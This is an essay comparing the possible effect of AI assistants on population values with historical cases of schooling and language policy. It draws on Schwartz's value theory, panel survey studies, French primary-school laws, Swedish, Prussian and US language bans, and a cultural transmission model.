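# How AI assistants could shift a population's values, compared with the history of schooling and language policy

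## What values are and how they pass between generations

For two centuries, governments have used schools, textbooks and language rules to change what populations value, and economists and political scientists have since measured how well this worked. AI assistants (products built on large language models that answer questions, converse or help people write) now play a part in many everyday decisions, and experiments show that writing or talking with one can change a person's opinions. Whether assistants could also shift a population's values, as schooling sometimes did, depends largely on what counts as a value and how often adults change theirs.

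### Values and attitudes

*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) gives the example of a person who is offered a better-paid job in another city but whose partner would rather stay put. The person may like the job and dislike the city. These are attitudes, favourable or unfavourable views of one particular thing. The decision is hard, though, because getting ahead and the partner's happiness both matter to this person. Those are values, general goals that a person uses to weigh choices across many situations, and the same two will conflict again over a late meeting or a school play.

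Values help explain attitudes, sometimes in surprisingly specific ways. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, describe research in Italy, Spain and Germany on who expects immigration to do harm. People who cared strongly about the stability of society tended to expect harm, but caring about one's own safety did not predict this expectation. A persuasive fact could therefore change someone's attitude to immigration without changing how much they value social stability. So evidence that an institution changed attitudes is weaker evidence, probably much weaker, that it changed values.

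### Schwartz's circle

The most widely used map of values comes from the Israeli psychologist Shalom Schwartz, who in 1992 proposed ten basic values that people in all societies recognize. He arranged them in a circle according to which ones a single act can serve together. Defying a boss, for instance, expresses both self-direction and stimulation but offends against conformity, so the first two are neighbours and conformity lies far from both. Schwartz thinks of the circle as a continuum, like the colour wheel, which one can cut more or less finely. The 2012 revision cuts the same circle into nineteen. For most purposes four higher-order groups are enough:

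| Higher-order group | Basic values | Emphasis | Focus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness to change | Self-direction, stimulation | New ideas, actions and experiences | Personal |
| Self-enhancement | Achievement, power | One's own interests | Personal |
| Conservation | Security, conformity, tradition | Order, self-restraint, avoiding change | Social |
| Self-transcendence | Benevolence, universalism | The interests of others | Social |

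The tenth value, hedonism, belongs partly to openness to change and partly to self-enhancement. Openness to change conflicts with conservation, and self-enhancement conflicts with self-transcendence. Schwartz (2022) holds that people everywhere feel both conflicts. The job offer mostly involves the second. The last column divides the values more coarsely, into those concerned with outcomes for oneself and those concerned with other people or established institutions. This division doesn't match the four groups perfectly, because in the refined theory the wish for safety in one's own surroundings has a personal focus but belongs to conservation.

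To measure the nineteen values, Schwartz and colleagues wrote 57 one-sentence portraits of people with different goals, three for each value, and asked respondents how similar each person was to themselves. Answers from 6,059 people in ten countries largely reproduced the predicted circle. These were convenience samples with many students, which is tolerable for testing a structure but would be useless for ranking countries. Schwartz's *An Overview of the Schwartz Theory of Basic Values* (2012) draws on findings from 82 countries and reports that, to his surprise, most societies on average put the values in a similar order, even though individuals differ substantially in their priorities.

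The circle also limits how values can change. *The structure of intraindividual value change* (Bardi, Lee and colleagues, 2009) found in four longitudinal studies that when one value became more important to a person, its neighbours rose slightly and the values opposite it fell. On this account, a school that makes obedience more important to children should also make independence less important to them, even if nobody intended it.

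Short experiments are easier to interpret if we distinguish a person's overall hierarchy of values, which usually changes slowly, over years, from their value priorities, meaning the weight they give one value relative to the others at a given moment. Value priorities respond to context and are fairly easy to shift, and the priorities active during a decision best predict the choice. Rahman and colleagues cite a review of 25 experiments that found small-to-medium effects on reported priorities, mostly from exercises that named the values in question or asked people to give reasons for them. The effect of one thirty-minute exercise was still detectable four weeks later. That is impressive for such a short exercise, but it falls well short of showing a change in the overall hierarchy.

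### Parents, teachers and peers

Researchers who study how culture evolves distinguish three ways people learn from one another, a scheme that Mesoudi (2024), in *Cultural Evolution*, traces to Cavalli-Sforza and Feldman. Vertical transmission is learning from parents. Oblique transmission is learning from other members of the parents' generation, and here it also includes learning from the institutions they run, especially schools. Horizontal transmission is learning from peers. Culture changes faster through peers than through parents because a habit can pass through a dozen friends in a year, whereas each step from parent to child takes a generation.

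The dominant pathway depends on the trait. Tamariz, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural transmission of attitudes and behaviours from parents, peers and grandparents*, surveyed 1,905 Australian university students and 4,000 of their parents, grandparents and friends. Family resemblance was strongest for religiosity, politics, environmentalism and health habits, and weaker for music, reading and media use. Friends also resembled each other, but some of that likeness involves no learning because people choose friends who are already like them. Simulations suggested that influences from outside both family and friends predominated for left-wing views and for having no religion. These influences probably include schools and media, but the survey cannot tell them apart. Parents also respond when a school teaches their children something they dislike, and economists have built a formal model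 of this response.

### Changed minds and changed generations

A population's average values can shift because people change their minds, or because younger generations with different values replace older ones, a process called cohort replacement. The Economist's *Societies change their minds faster than people do* gives an unusually clear example of the second. In 1972, 42% of Americans wanted to ban communist books from public libraries, including 55% of those born before 1928 but only 25% of those aged 26 or younger. By 2019, support had fallen to a quarter of the population, though views within each birth cohort had barely changed. The people born before 1928 had died, and millennials, who strongly opposed a ban, had grown up.

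To find out how typical this is, researchers need panel surveys, which put the same questions to the same people several times. Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, took 183 questions from the US General Social Survey, which between 2006 and 2014 interviewed panels of adults three times over four years. They set two models against each other. Under "active updating", a person starts from their last answer and adjusts it, so changes last. Under "settled dispositions", each person has a fixed baseline and wobbles around it. The two predict different things about the third interview:

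expected y₃ = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

Here y₁, y₂ and y₃ are a person's answers in order, α is a constant, β measures how predictable the third answer is from the first two, and φ is the share of the weight given to the second answer. If people's answers only fluctuate around a stable level, the first two are equally informative and φ is 0.5, but if changes last, φ moves towards 1.

For most questions φ was between 0.5 and 0.6, which implies little lasting change. For example, of 2,259 people asked whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion, 257 switched sides between the first and second interviews. If all of them were wavering without a lasting change of mind, about half, or 129, should have given the new answer again in the third interview, but 147 did. The extra 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, are the evidence for lasting change, and this question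 had a higher φ than three-quarters of the others. About 40% of the questions showed no lasting change. The main exception was gay rights, where all six questions showed lasting change at a time when party leaders were publicly changing their positions.

The constant α absorbs any movement that carries everybody in the same direction, so φ does not measure it. This matters because a new mass institution might push a whole population in one direction. A second method by the same researchers partly addresses this problem. In *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, Vaisey and Kiley (2021) treated each question in each panel as a separate case, 536 in all. The settled-dispositions model fitted better in 71% of cases and the active-updating model in 16%. A much stricter model, which allowed no lasting change in individuals and no change in the average,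 still fitted 83% of cases acceptably.

Lersch (2023), in *Change in personal culture over the life course*, used six panels from five countries that ran longer than four years and found lasting individual change on most of 428 measures. The changes were small, averaging about 0.07 standard deviations (the usual measure of how widely answers spread) per decade, according to *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture*, by Edelmann, Kiley and colleagues. That paper pooled 609 measures and estimated how much of the systematic difference in answers, excluding noise, came from people changing during the survey. The median was 9.4%, and the highest figure for any question was 26%. The remainder does not all come from childhood, since a person who joins a panel at sixty brings forty years of adult experience. A conference paper of August 2026, *Incremental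 Predictive Gain from Change*, similarly found that on several questions in a British panel, allowing for systematic personal change barely improved predictions of people's answers.

For most attitudes, then, the default expectation should be that adults' views stay roughly the same and that lasting change comes with new cohorts. *Political socialisation in the UK* (2025) attributes thirty years of movement towards social liberalism in Britain mainly to generational replacement, while economic attitudes rose and fell in cycles. But panel studies only show how adults responded to the circumstances they lived in, and Vaisey and Kiley add that settled attitudes may update if circumstances change.

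### The formative years

Cohort replacement can only work if something shapes each generation's values while it is young. The formative-years hypothesis, associated with the political scientist Ronald Inglehart, holds that social and political views are most open to change between childhood and early adulthood and become more fixed afterwards. Some of Kiley and Vaisey's results fit this hypothesis well. For example, they found no sign that people over 30 updated their views on whether others can be trusted. However, most questions showed no consistent age pattern, and on eight questions older people updated more than younger people.

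Direct measurements of Schwartz's values give the hypothesis qualified support. The usual statistic is rank-order stability, the correlation between people's rankings at two points in time, where 1 means everyone kept the same rank. *Stability and change of basic personal values in mid-to-late adolescence* found correlations from 0.30 to 0.56 over three years. For people in their twenties, *Stability and change of basic personal values in early adulthood* (2016) reports an average of 0.69 over four years and 0.77 over the next four. These figures probably exaggerate the difference somewhat, because the adolescent study used the nineteen narrower values, and narrower scales tend to be noisier.

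*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) followed Germans in two long-running panels and found that values keep developing in adulthood, but more slowly than in youth. Smallenbroek and Stanciu's *Age and gender differences in the value development of Dutch adults* tracked 10,860 people aged 25 to 70 over eleven years and found few differences between cohorts. This is a bigger problem for the hypothesis that youth has a lasting effect on each generation's values, since one would then expect more differences. Older people do lean towards conservation in one-off surveys, but, as *Individual and generational value change in an adult population* points out, such surveys cannot show whether that comes from being old or from having been young in a different era.

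The hypothesis implies that schooling changes a population's values slowly. A school reform might raise some value by half a standard deviation in every child it reaches. Ten years after the first of these children turn 18, they would make up about a sixth of adults aged 18 to 78, and the average among all those adults would have risen by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The average would take sixty years to rise by the full half. An influence that reached adults of every age at once could work faster, but it would be acting on the people whose values are hardest to change.

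### Averages, spread and cause

A change in a population's average in one direction is a common shift. A fall in the spread of views, ideas or styles across people is homogenization. The two are easy to run together, and either can happen without the other. Take five people who rate the importance of achievement from 0 to 10:

| | Ratings | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 2, 4, 5, 6, 8 | 5 | 2.0 |
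| Common shift only | 3, 5, 6, 7, 9 | 6 | 2.0 |
| Homogenization only | 4, 5, 5, 5, 6 | 5 | 0.6 |
| Both | 5, 6, 6, 6, 7 | 6 | 0.6 |

In the second row, everyone has moved, but they disagree as much as before. Rank-order stability is a perfect 1, which is another reason not to treat stability figures as proof that nothing changed. Dividing the one-point rise by the original standard deviation of 2 gives an effect size, written d, of 0.5, which can be compared across studies that use different scales. If answers follow a bell curve, a d of 0.5 means the average person in the affected group scores higher than about 69% of the comparison group.

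Showing that an institution caused the difference is harder. A randomized experiment assigns the treatment by chance, so the groups should otherwise be alike. Rahman and colleagues, for instance, randomly assigned 200 US adults either to discuss a dilemma with a chatbot or to read a fixed text. They found a temporary common shift towards personal focus (d between 0.37 and 0.51) but no detectable homogenization.

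No government assigns children to school systems at random, so historians of schooling need substitutes for random assignment, such as a reform that reaches different places at different times. If province A changes its curriculum in 1980 and province B in 1990, researchers can compare people in A who were just young enough to get the new lessons with people who had just left school, then subtract the difference between the same birth years in B. This works only if values in the two provinces would have changed by the same amount without the reform, but governments may well reform first where opinion is already shifting.

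Another substitute is to compare places just above and just below a size threshold in a law. If a law requires every village of 500 or more inhabitants to open a school, villages of 490 and 510 should be much alike except for the school. The comparison is persuasive near the threshold, but it doesn't show how schools affect cities. It also fails if mayors adjust their headcounts or if another law uses the same cut-off. All these designs need people whom the institution did not reach, and a product that launches in most of the world within a few months leaves very few of them.

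The effects of schools and AI assistants on values can be compared by their speed, their persistence and the resistance they meet. Speed is the size of the shift relative to the time it took, whether decades of policy or minutes of conversation. Persistence is how much of the shift remains after the lessons or conversations stop. Resistance includes refusal, evasion and backlash, in which a policy strengthens the identity or value it was meant to weaken. Backlash is easy to miss in an average. If half a population moves one point towards what the school teaches and the other half moves one point away, the average does not change.

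## How French schools spread a common language, 1789 to 1914

France is the standard example of a state that used schools to give its people a common language. Lespoux (2021) observes that what the French had in common under the monarchy was being subjects of the king. Blanc and Kubo (2021), in *Schools, Language, and Nations*, state that only ten percent of the population spoke French at the time of the Revolution. Southerners spoke varieties of Occitan, many northerners spoke close relatives of French, and Bretons, Basques, Flemings, Catalans and Alsatians had their own languages.

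The ten percent figure appears to come from Henri Grégoire, a priest and revolutionary politician who estimated in 1794 that three million people out of twenty-nine million could speak French. Grégoire wanted to wipe out the dialects, so he had a reason to make the problem look large. He also estimated that six million people knew no French and another six million could barely hold a conversation in it. That leaves about fourteen million in between, so the ten percent figure is probably best read as the share who spoke French well.

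On 4 June 1794 Grégoire read the revolutionary parliament an address to the nation that urged citizens to speak only French (*Adresse aux Français sur la nécessité d’établir l’uniformité de la langue française*, in the Archives parlementaires). He warned that if ordinary people did not know French, the few who did would hold all the public offices and become a new aristocracy. A deputy then proposed translating the address into all the dialects, but his colleagues, who at first thought he was joking, voted the idea down.

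### The Guizot and Ferry laws

The revolutionaries also planned a national system of primary schools, but none of their plans survived the political turmoil. A working system came only with the law of 28 June 1833, named after François Guizot, then minister of public instruction. It required every municipality with more than 500 inhabitants to open a primary school for boys. The schools had to teach French, French history and geography from state-approved textbooks.

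*French* (Blanc and Kubo, 2023) reports that about two-thirds of municipalities with around 500 inhabitants already offered some form of teaching, though only a third had a school. The teacher might be a priest, a retired soldier or the local innkeeper, and classes often ran for only a few months a year. Among the smaller municipalities that offered teaching before the law, 63% taught religion and 43% taught reading and writing, but only 1% taught history. Blanc and Kubo therefore think the law mattered mostly because it standardized lessons and teacher training.

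The number of schools almost doubled in less than a decade, and the number of pupils rose from 1.3 million in 1829 to 4.6 million in 1872. Parents could legally keep their children at home until education minister Jules Ferry's laws of 1881 and 1882 made primary schooling free, secular and compulsory.

### Villages on either side of 500 inhabitants

In places that built more schools after 1833, speech was, if anything, further from French in 1900, presumably because people there had spoken so little French to begin with. Comparing places by how many schools they built would therefore misstate the schools' effect. Comparing villages just above and just below the 500-inhabitant threshold avoids this problem.

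Blanc and Kubo measured speech using a language atlas. Between 1897 and 1901, Edmond Edmont, an assistant to the linguist Jules Gilliéron, visited 577 French municipalities and recorded how people there pronounced 1,920 words and phrases. He usually questioned only one or two people in each place, but he asked them for the common speech of the village rather than their own. The timing suits their study because most adults in 1900 had finished their schooling before the Ferry laws.

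Blanc and Kubo took fifty basic words from the atlas, such as "dog", "hand" and "rain", and counted how many letters they would have to insert, delete or replace to turn the local form into the one used near Paris. The French for "sky", for instance, is *ciel*, while some villages in the south-west said *cel* or *ceu*. In ordinary spelling, *cel* is one change away from *ciel* and *ceu* is two. Dividing by the four letters of the longer word gives distances of 0.25 and 0.5. Blanc and Kubo did this with phonetic transcriptions and averaged the results, so that each village had a distance from French between 0 and 1. They then estimated:

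distanceᵢ = α + β × schoolᵢ + f(populationᵢ) + εᵢ

The variable schoolᵢ is 1 if village i had more than 500 inhabitants in 1836, when the law was taking effect, and 0 if it had fewer. The function f allows speech to vary gradually with village size, α is a constant and εᵢ covers everything else. The estimate of interest is β, the jump in speech at 500 inhabitants.

| Villages compared | Number | Jump in distance (β) | Relative to villages below the line |
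|---|---|---|---|
| Within 139 inhabitants of the line, simple averages | 60 | −0.09 | −19% |
| Within 287 inhabitants, straight-line trend | 123 | −0.11 | −22% |
| Within 327 inhabitants, curved trend | 141 | −0.11 | −22% |

Speech in villages subject to the law was thus about a fifth closer to French. The estimates are imprecise because there were so few villages, and the 90% confidence interval for the first row runs from 10% to 28%. The standardized coefficients imply an effect size (d) of at least 0.6, relative to the variation between villages rather than between people. About three-quarters of the effect came from the language itself and the rest from accent. *The Making of France* (Blanc and Kubo, 2026), a later version of the same study, again concludes that state schooling made language more uniform.

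They call this homogenization, though β measures a common shift towards the speech of Paris. Differences between villages' speech would also have narrowed if the villages whose speech was furthest from French shifted most, and the effect was indeed larger in the Occitan south.

A fifth is also the least these villages could have moved towards French after 1833, if villages below the line were drifting towards it too. For example, the average distance might have been 0.6 in 1833 and fallen by 1900 to 0.5 in villages below the line and 0.4 in villages above it. The comparison in 1900 would then show a reduction of 20%, but the villages above the line would have closed a third of their original distance. Blanc and Kubo call the change particularly rapid, and perhaps it was for a language, but it took almost seventy years and left a distance of about 0.4.

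Blanc and Kubo found no unusual cluster of villages just above or below 500 inhabitants, so mayors probably did not adjust their headcounts. An 1831 municipal law used the same cut-off, barring close relatives from serving together on councils in villages above it, but that rule seems unlikely to have changed how villagers spoke. A later law on girls' schools also used 500 inhabitants. But when Blanc and Kubo applied the cut-off to population counts from the later nineteenth century, the jump disappeared, which suggests that later laws did not cause it.

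The jump also disappeared with the 1841 count. This is slightly worrying, because few villages can have changed much in size in five years, so the result may depend on a handful of places close to the cutoff. There are no village-level records of which schools opened after the law, so the estimate is of the effect of being subject to the law, not of having a school.

### Elites, families and railways

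Blanc and Kubo attribute the schools' success partly to local elites. The schools had a larger effect in areas that had many subscribers to the *Encyclopédie*, the Enlightenment reference work, in the 1770s, while an area's wealth made no difference to the effect. In one city, Besançon, most subscribers whose occupations are known were lawyers, officers, administrators and the like. Men of this kind ran the municipal councils, which voted money for schools and supervised the teachers.

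Blanc and Kubo's other explanation is that families wanted schooling. The effect was larger where pupil numbers rose most after 1833 and where industry used more steam power. They take steam power as a sign that education paid. These comparisons divide an already small sample, and Blanc and Kubo advise caution. Pupil numbers are an especially doubtful measure of demand, because a good new school would attract pupils even if their parents had not wanted one beforehand. Guizot complained in 1834 that 21,000 municipalities either felt no need for primary schooling or did not dare do what it would take to provide it.

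The historian Eugen Weber argued in *Peasants into Frenchmen* (1976) that much of the countryside became French only between about 1870 and 1914, as roads, railways, conscription and national markets brought villagers into contact with the rest of the country. On his account, schools succeeded once these changes had made their lessons useful. A young man who would serve in the army with men from other regions, or look for work in a distant town, needed French more than his grandfather, who rarely went further than the nearest market.

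I think these accounts conflict less than they appear to.

Distance from a railway in 1870 did not change abruptly at the 500-inhabitant threshold, so railways cannot explain why villages just above it spoke more French. But railways and conscription affected villages of 490 and 510 people alike, so Blanc and Kubo's comparison cannot measure their contribution. The linguistic distance from standard French that remained in 1900 leaves plenty of room for Weber's causes. The result on steam power, if it holds up, also supports his view that schooling took hold where it was useful.

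### What governments wanted

Guizot's adviser Paul Lorain wrote that each school should be "a colony of French language in a conquered land". Schooling also had aims besides national unity. UC San Diego's *Educate to Indoctrinate* summarizes research by the political scientist Agustina Paglayan, who argues that states built mass schooling mainly to produce obedience. In her account, rulers became willing to pay for such schools just after a revolt, to teach children to respect authority.

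Paglayan's evidence includes enrolment records from 40 countries in Europe and Latin America between 1828 and 2015. In non-democracies that had a civil war, about 20% of children attended primary school before the war. Twenty years after it broke out, enrolment was 11 percentage points higher than expected from the trend in countries without a civil war. This estimate is based on only twelve countries, and Paglayan accepts that other upheavals at the same time could explain some of the rise.

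Her closer study of Chile is more convincing about motives. After a civil war in 1859, the government passed a national school law and then expanded schooling most in Atacama, the province that had been hardest to defeat. It did much less in provinces whose revolts it had put down easily. The president had barely mentioned primary schools in his speeches before the war, but a month after it ended he told Congress that they were its most urgent task. France fits the pattern too. Guizot's law followed two years of popular unrest, and he wrote that teaching children to respect the sovereign and the laws would help guarantee order.

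Critics of Paglayan's *Raised to Obey* (2024) think it focuses too much on rulers. The historian Jonathan Zimmerman, in Education Next's *The Exceptionally Important Role of American Schools*, objects that she never makes clear who counts as an elite. This is a serious problem, because a theory about threatened elites is hard to refute if any worried politician counts as one. Zimmerman adds that many poor and black Americans embraced schools as a way to improve their lives. Matus, in *Is Education Always a Form of Dominance?*, finds too little in the book about teachers, parents and pupils, and points out that Czech-language schools under Austria-Hungary became a means of cultural revival.

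Most of these objections concern how people used schools, while Paglayan's claim is about why governments built them, so both sides could be right. A government might open a school to make a village obedient, and a family might send a son there so he could become a clerk.

### National loyalty a century later

It is doubtful that French schools made people more obedient. The regime that passed Guizot's law fell to a revolution in 1848, although most of the children it had schooled were still young. In the 2023 version of their paper, Blanc and Kubo examine national loyalty instead. They find that villages above the 500-inhabitant threshold were more likely to be the birthplace of someone who received a medal for resisting the German occupation in the Second World War, and less likely to be the birthplace of someone who joined the Gestapo or the Waffen-SS. If schooling caused this, it encouraged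 attachment to the nation more than obedience, since members of the Resistance were defying the French government of the time.

In a 1969 referendum on giving more power to the regions, support was 2 to 6 percentage points lower in villages above the line. This finding covers only Lorraine and Provence, and the vote was a poor test of attitudes to central government because President de Gaulle had promised to resign if he lost.

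These findings also call for caution because the Ferry laws applied on both sides of the line after 1882, so the voters of 1969 had all grown up under compulsory schooling. Any difference must have passed down through families and communities for several generations, which is possible but would be remarkable. Blanc and Kubo also tested several other outcomes, including votes for the far right in 2002 and 2017, and the more outcomes researchers test, the more likely some are to differ by chance. The evidence that schools changed language is considerably stronger than the evidence that they changed values.

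### Swedish schools in Finnish-speaking villages

Language and loyalty can also change in different directions. *Education, Language, and Identity* (Sandström, 2026) studies Tornedalen, a mostly Finnish-speaking region of northern Sweden on the border with Finland. From 1889 the Swedish state offered to pay for primary schools there if they taught only in Swedish. Parishes could refuse, but they still had to provide schooling, and many were poor. Twenty-two of these schools had opened by 1897.

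Sandström compared people who were aged 4 to 12 when a school opened within five kilometres with people from the same villages who were 13 to 21, and so too old to attend. She then subtracted the difference between the same age groups in similar villages more than ten kilometres from any of the schools. She measured assimilation by the names these people later gave their children, scored from 0 to 100, with higher scores for names that were more common among Swedes relative to other groups.

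People young enough to attend the new schools chose names that were 1.3 points less Swedish, against an average of 20. The effect was 1.7 points among men and a statistically insignificant 0.8 among women. Sandström emphasizes this contrast, partly because the schools also raised the share of men, but not women, who later reported having any education. But the two naming estimates are so imprecise that the difference between them could easily be due to chance.

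Meanwhile, the surrounding community was becoming more Swedish. Parents gave children born after a school opened more Swedish names than they had given the older siblings. Sandström concludes that the resistance came from people's own experience of the schools, not from pressure by their neighbours. The resistance was a mild form of the backlash that some other language bans provoked, and it did not save the language. People on the Swedish side of the border now mainly speak Swedish.

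This contradicts the French results less directly than it may seem. Sandström observed the choices of the first pupils, while Blanc and Kubo's evidence on identity begins a century after Guizot's law. The first Breton or Occitan pupils may have resented their schools just as much, and their great-grandchildren may have forgotten that resentment.

### Compulsion, language, teachers and jobs

Four things helped these schools spread a language: compulsion, a single language of instruction, trained teachers, and jobs that rewarded people for learning it. Teachers were forcing pupils to use French decades before France made attendance compulsory. They often hit pupils who spoke another language or made them carry a token of shame, especially in Brittany and the Occitan south. *Rewriting the Nation*, a study of textbooks and language planning after 1870, counts the humiliation of minority-language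 speakers among the harms done in creating a French national identity. In Tornedalen, in northern Sweden, the ban on Finnish in schools lasted until 1957.

Schools taught almost entirely in the national language. In 1863, by Weber's count, only 92 of France's 65,338 public primary schools taught in a local dialect. In Sweden, Tornedalen's schools required Swedish from a child's first day, and by 1912 Finnish was no longer in the curriculum.

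A rule like this needs teachers who can and will follow it. France had three teacher-training colleges in 1828 and seventy-two by 1834, and by 1846 their graduates made up over 40% of primary teachers. Most graduates had to teach for ten years, and inspectors visited every year to check, among other things, that they used only authorized books. The state also raised their minimum salary sixfold by 1880, which made teaching one of the better jobs open to a villager who had learned good French.

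Knowing French brought rewards even before schools spread the language. *Linguistic Politics During the French Revolution* describes Parisian French on the eve of the Revolution as indispensable to anyone who wanted to rise in society, though most peasants did not understand it. Knowing French also made it easier to deal with officials. In *Literacy and State–Society Interactions*, Zhang and Lee (2020) used records of how people followed marriage regulations and found that as literacy rose in a region, its people dealt more with local authorities. They attribute this partly to lower language and skill barriers, which would have mattered even to people who felt no loyalty to the state. A teacher's punishments stop when a child leaves school, but an adult who needs French at work keeps using it and has a reason to teach it to the next generation.

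## Forced assimilation and the resistance it met, 1871 to the 1980s

Many families in nineteenth-century France had practical reasons to want their children to learn French. Other governments imposed a language or a creed on minorities they distrusted, and some of these policies strengthened the identities they were meant to weaken.

### Poles and Catholics in Prussia

Prussia, which dominated the German Empire founded in 1871, tried to assimilate two minorities at once. One was the Poles, whose schooling Cinnirella and Schüler describe in *La fabrique d’une nation* (2024), a collection of essays on nation-building. Under an 1842 rule, schools taught in the language most of their pupils spoke. After 1871, German gradually became the only language of instruction, and lessons in German and history, meant to produce loyal citizens, filled more than half the timetable.

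Poles responded by building their own society, with Polish banks, clubs and cooperatives, and used confirmation classes to pass on Polish culture. In Posen, the province the policy targeted most, the share of pupils who spoke Polish rose. Cinnirella and Schüler say they can't tell whether this was because people identified more strongly with Polish or because of migration into and out of the province.

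The evidence on Catholics is somewhat better. Priests inspected Prussia's local schools for free until a law of 1872 allowed the government to replace them with salaried officials. The officials took over earlier in some places than in others. School enrolment rose where they did, but mainly in areas with both Protestants and Catholics. In the mostly Catholic counties of western Prussia, enrolment didn't change, and more pupils went to private schools. Catholic parents also kept their children out of military parades in honour of the emperor.

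Another Prussian policy, state funding of schools, won more support. Between 1886 and 1911 the central state's share of school spending rose from 10% to over 40%, mostly through subsidies for teachers' pay. Where the share rose more, parties that backed the Prussian state gained votes. The link was stronger for spending on teachers than on buildings, and it was still strong fifteen years later, when the pupils were becoming old enough to vote. This is only a correlation, and the spending did not increase support among groups that already opposed the government, such as industrial workers.

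### The ban on German in Indiana and Ohio

The best-measured case of backlash comes from the United States, where Germans were the minority. In 1900 German immigrants and their children made up more than 10% of the population. Many of the children went to church schools that taught partly in German, and in Cincinnati and Indianapolis some public schools taught in German for half the day. Other Americans generally considered Germans law-abiding and quick to assimilate.

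This changed when the United States entered the First World War in 1917. Mobs threatened German-Americans with tar and feathers, and Iowa prohibited German on the telephone. In 1919 Indiana and Ohio banned German from elementary schools, including church schools, both as a subject and as a language of instruction. In 1923 the Supreme Court struck down laws of this kind as they applied to private schools.

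*Backlash* (Fouka, 2020) studied what happened to the children who were at school during the bans. An earlier version (Fouka, 2016) used the 1920 census to identify 30,987 boys and men with German-born parents. All of them lived in counties along the borders of Indiana and Ohio with Michigan and Kentucky, two states without language laws. Fouka found 14,593 of them again in the 1930 or 1940 census by matching names and birth years.

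Fouka compared men born from 1903 onwards, who were young enough to be at school under the ban, with older men from the same states. She then subtracted the difference between the same age groups in Michigan and Kentucky. Hostility to Germans affected adults too, and it faded after the war. This makes it less likely that German-Americans clung to their identity because of greater hostility in Indiana and Ohio, rather than because of the bans it may have led to. Michigan also had a vigorous campaign against German, and Fouka attributes its failure largely to chance.

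In the Second World War, these men had to decide whether to fight against their parents' country. Fouka used army records to identify which of the men who joined between 1940 and 1942 had volunteered. In Michigan and Kentucky, volunteers were more common among younger men than older ones, but in Indiana and Ohio there was hardly any difference. She estimates that the ban lowered the share of volunteers by 7 percentage points, a large effect given that the average for the younger men was only 13%. The measure is a little rough, because a man who expected the draft could volunteer to choose his unit. Italian-Americans serve as a check because they had no comparable network of schools for a ban to disrupt, and the laws had no detectable effect among them.

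Affected men also gave their children more German names. Fouka scored each name from 0 to 100 by how much more common it was among people of German origin than among everyone else. The shift was about as large as the difference between Daniel, which was equally popular in both groups, and Franz. Older fathers chose almost equally German names in states with and without the ban. The effect was largest for fathers born between 1907 and 1912, who spent the most time at school under the ban. A general dislike of Germans in the two states would not easily explain this pattern.

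Affected men were also 4 to 6 percentage points more likely to have a German wife, according to Fouka's chapter in *La fabrique d’une nation*. This is the weakest of the three results. In Fouka's 2016 version, the simplest comparison showed that affected men were less likely to have a German wife, and the result reversed only after she accounted for the size of each state's German population. She could identify wives' origins only in the 1930 census, when the youngest men were just 18, so many had yet to marry.

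Because the study covers four states, the usual formulas may make the results look more certain than they are. Fouka therefore reassigned the bans at random to states and birth years 10,000 times and counted how often an imaginary ban produced an effect as large as the real ban's. The test supported the results for names and volunteering, but not the result for marriage.

### English-only laws in the rest of the country

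Indiana and Ohio were unusual in naming German; most states with a language law required schools to teach in English. Lleras-Muney and Shertzer (2015), in *Did the Americanization Movement Succeed?*, estimate that the share of pupils under English-only laws that also covered private schools rose from about 15% in 1910 to 47% in 1920. They used three censuses to study how immigrant children fared under these laws, then looked at adults in the 1940 census and in army records.

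The laws achieved very little. Literacy rose slightly among some foreign-born children, mainly those who lived in central cities or whose parents spoke no English. As adults, people who had gone to school under the laws earned no more than other immigrants and were no more likely to become citizens or serve in the army. But laws that raised the minimum age for a work permit kept children in school longer and raised their later earnings, and immigrants benefited more than natives.

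The English-only laws may have made so little difference because immigrant children were already becoming American quickly, according to a summary by SIOE, a society of economists who study institutions. An Italian or Polish teenager who wanted a job in Chicago needed English whatever the law required of schools.

This finding is more compatible with Fouka's than it seems. Lleras-Muney and Shertzer averaged over immigrants from all over Europe, many of whom had no schools in their own language to lose. They also measured army service, which is a weaker sign of loyalty than volunteering because many soldiers were drafted. The average may also hide some backlash. In later work, which she describes in *La fabrique d'une nation*, Fouka found that English-only laws reduced intermarriage among immigrants whose languages were furthest from English.

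### How parents can defeat a ban

Fouka's explanation for the backlash rests on a model by the economists Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier. A population contains a minority, i, whose share is q, and a majority, j. Every parent tries to pass on the family's culture, which is vertical transmission. Minority parents succeed with probability dᵢ and majority parents with probability dⱼ. If a parent fails, the child copies an adult picked at random from the whole population, a simple version of oblique transmission. From one generation to the next, the minority's share changes by:

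change in q = q(1 − q)(dᵢ − dⱼ)

Suppose the minority is 10% of the population (q = 0.10), its parents succeed 40% of the time (dᵢ = 0.4) and majority parents succeed 20% of the time (dⱼ = 0.2). The minority's share then rises by 0.10 × 0.90 × (0.4 − 0.2) = 0.018, to 0.118.

Counting children gives the same answer. Of 1,000 children, 100 have minority parents. Forty of these learn the minority culture at home, and the other 60 copy a random adult, who is from the minority in 6 cases. The remaining 900 children have majority parents, who pass their culture on to 180 of them. The other 720 copy a random adult, and 72 of them pick up the minority culture. In total, 40 + 6 + 72 = 118 children acquire the minority culture.

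In this model, the two groups' shares of the population change when one group's parents try harder to pass on their culture. The majority's size alone does not shrink the minority. If parents in both groups were equally successful, the shares would stay the same, because the many majority children who occasionally copy a minority adult would balance the few minority children who usually copy a majority one. Minority parents have more reason to try, because without parents' efforts, minority children would pick up the majority culture nine times out of ten, whereas majority children would pick up the minority culture only one time in ten.

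Now add a school. Suppose the minority's success rate of 0.40 comes from two sources, a home that succeeds with probability 0.25 and a minority-language school that succeeds with probability 0.20. Both fail 0.75 × 0.80 = 60% of the time, which leaves the 40% in the example. A ban reduces the school's contribution to zero, and the outcome then depends on what parents do:

| | Home | School | dᵢ | Minority share in next generation |
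|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 11.8% |
| Ban, parents do nothing new | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 | 10.5% |
| Ban, parents partly compensate | 0.31 | 0 | 0.31 | 11.0% |
| Ban, parents overcompensate | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | 12.7% |

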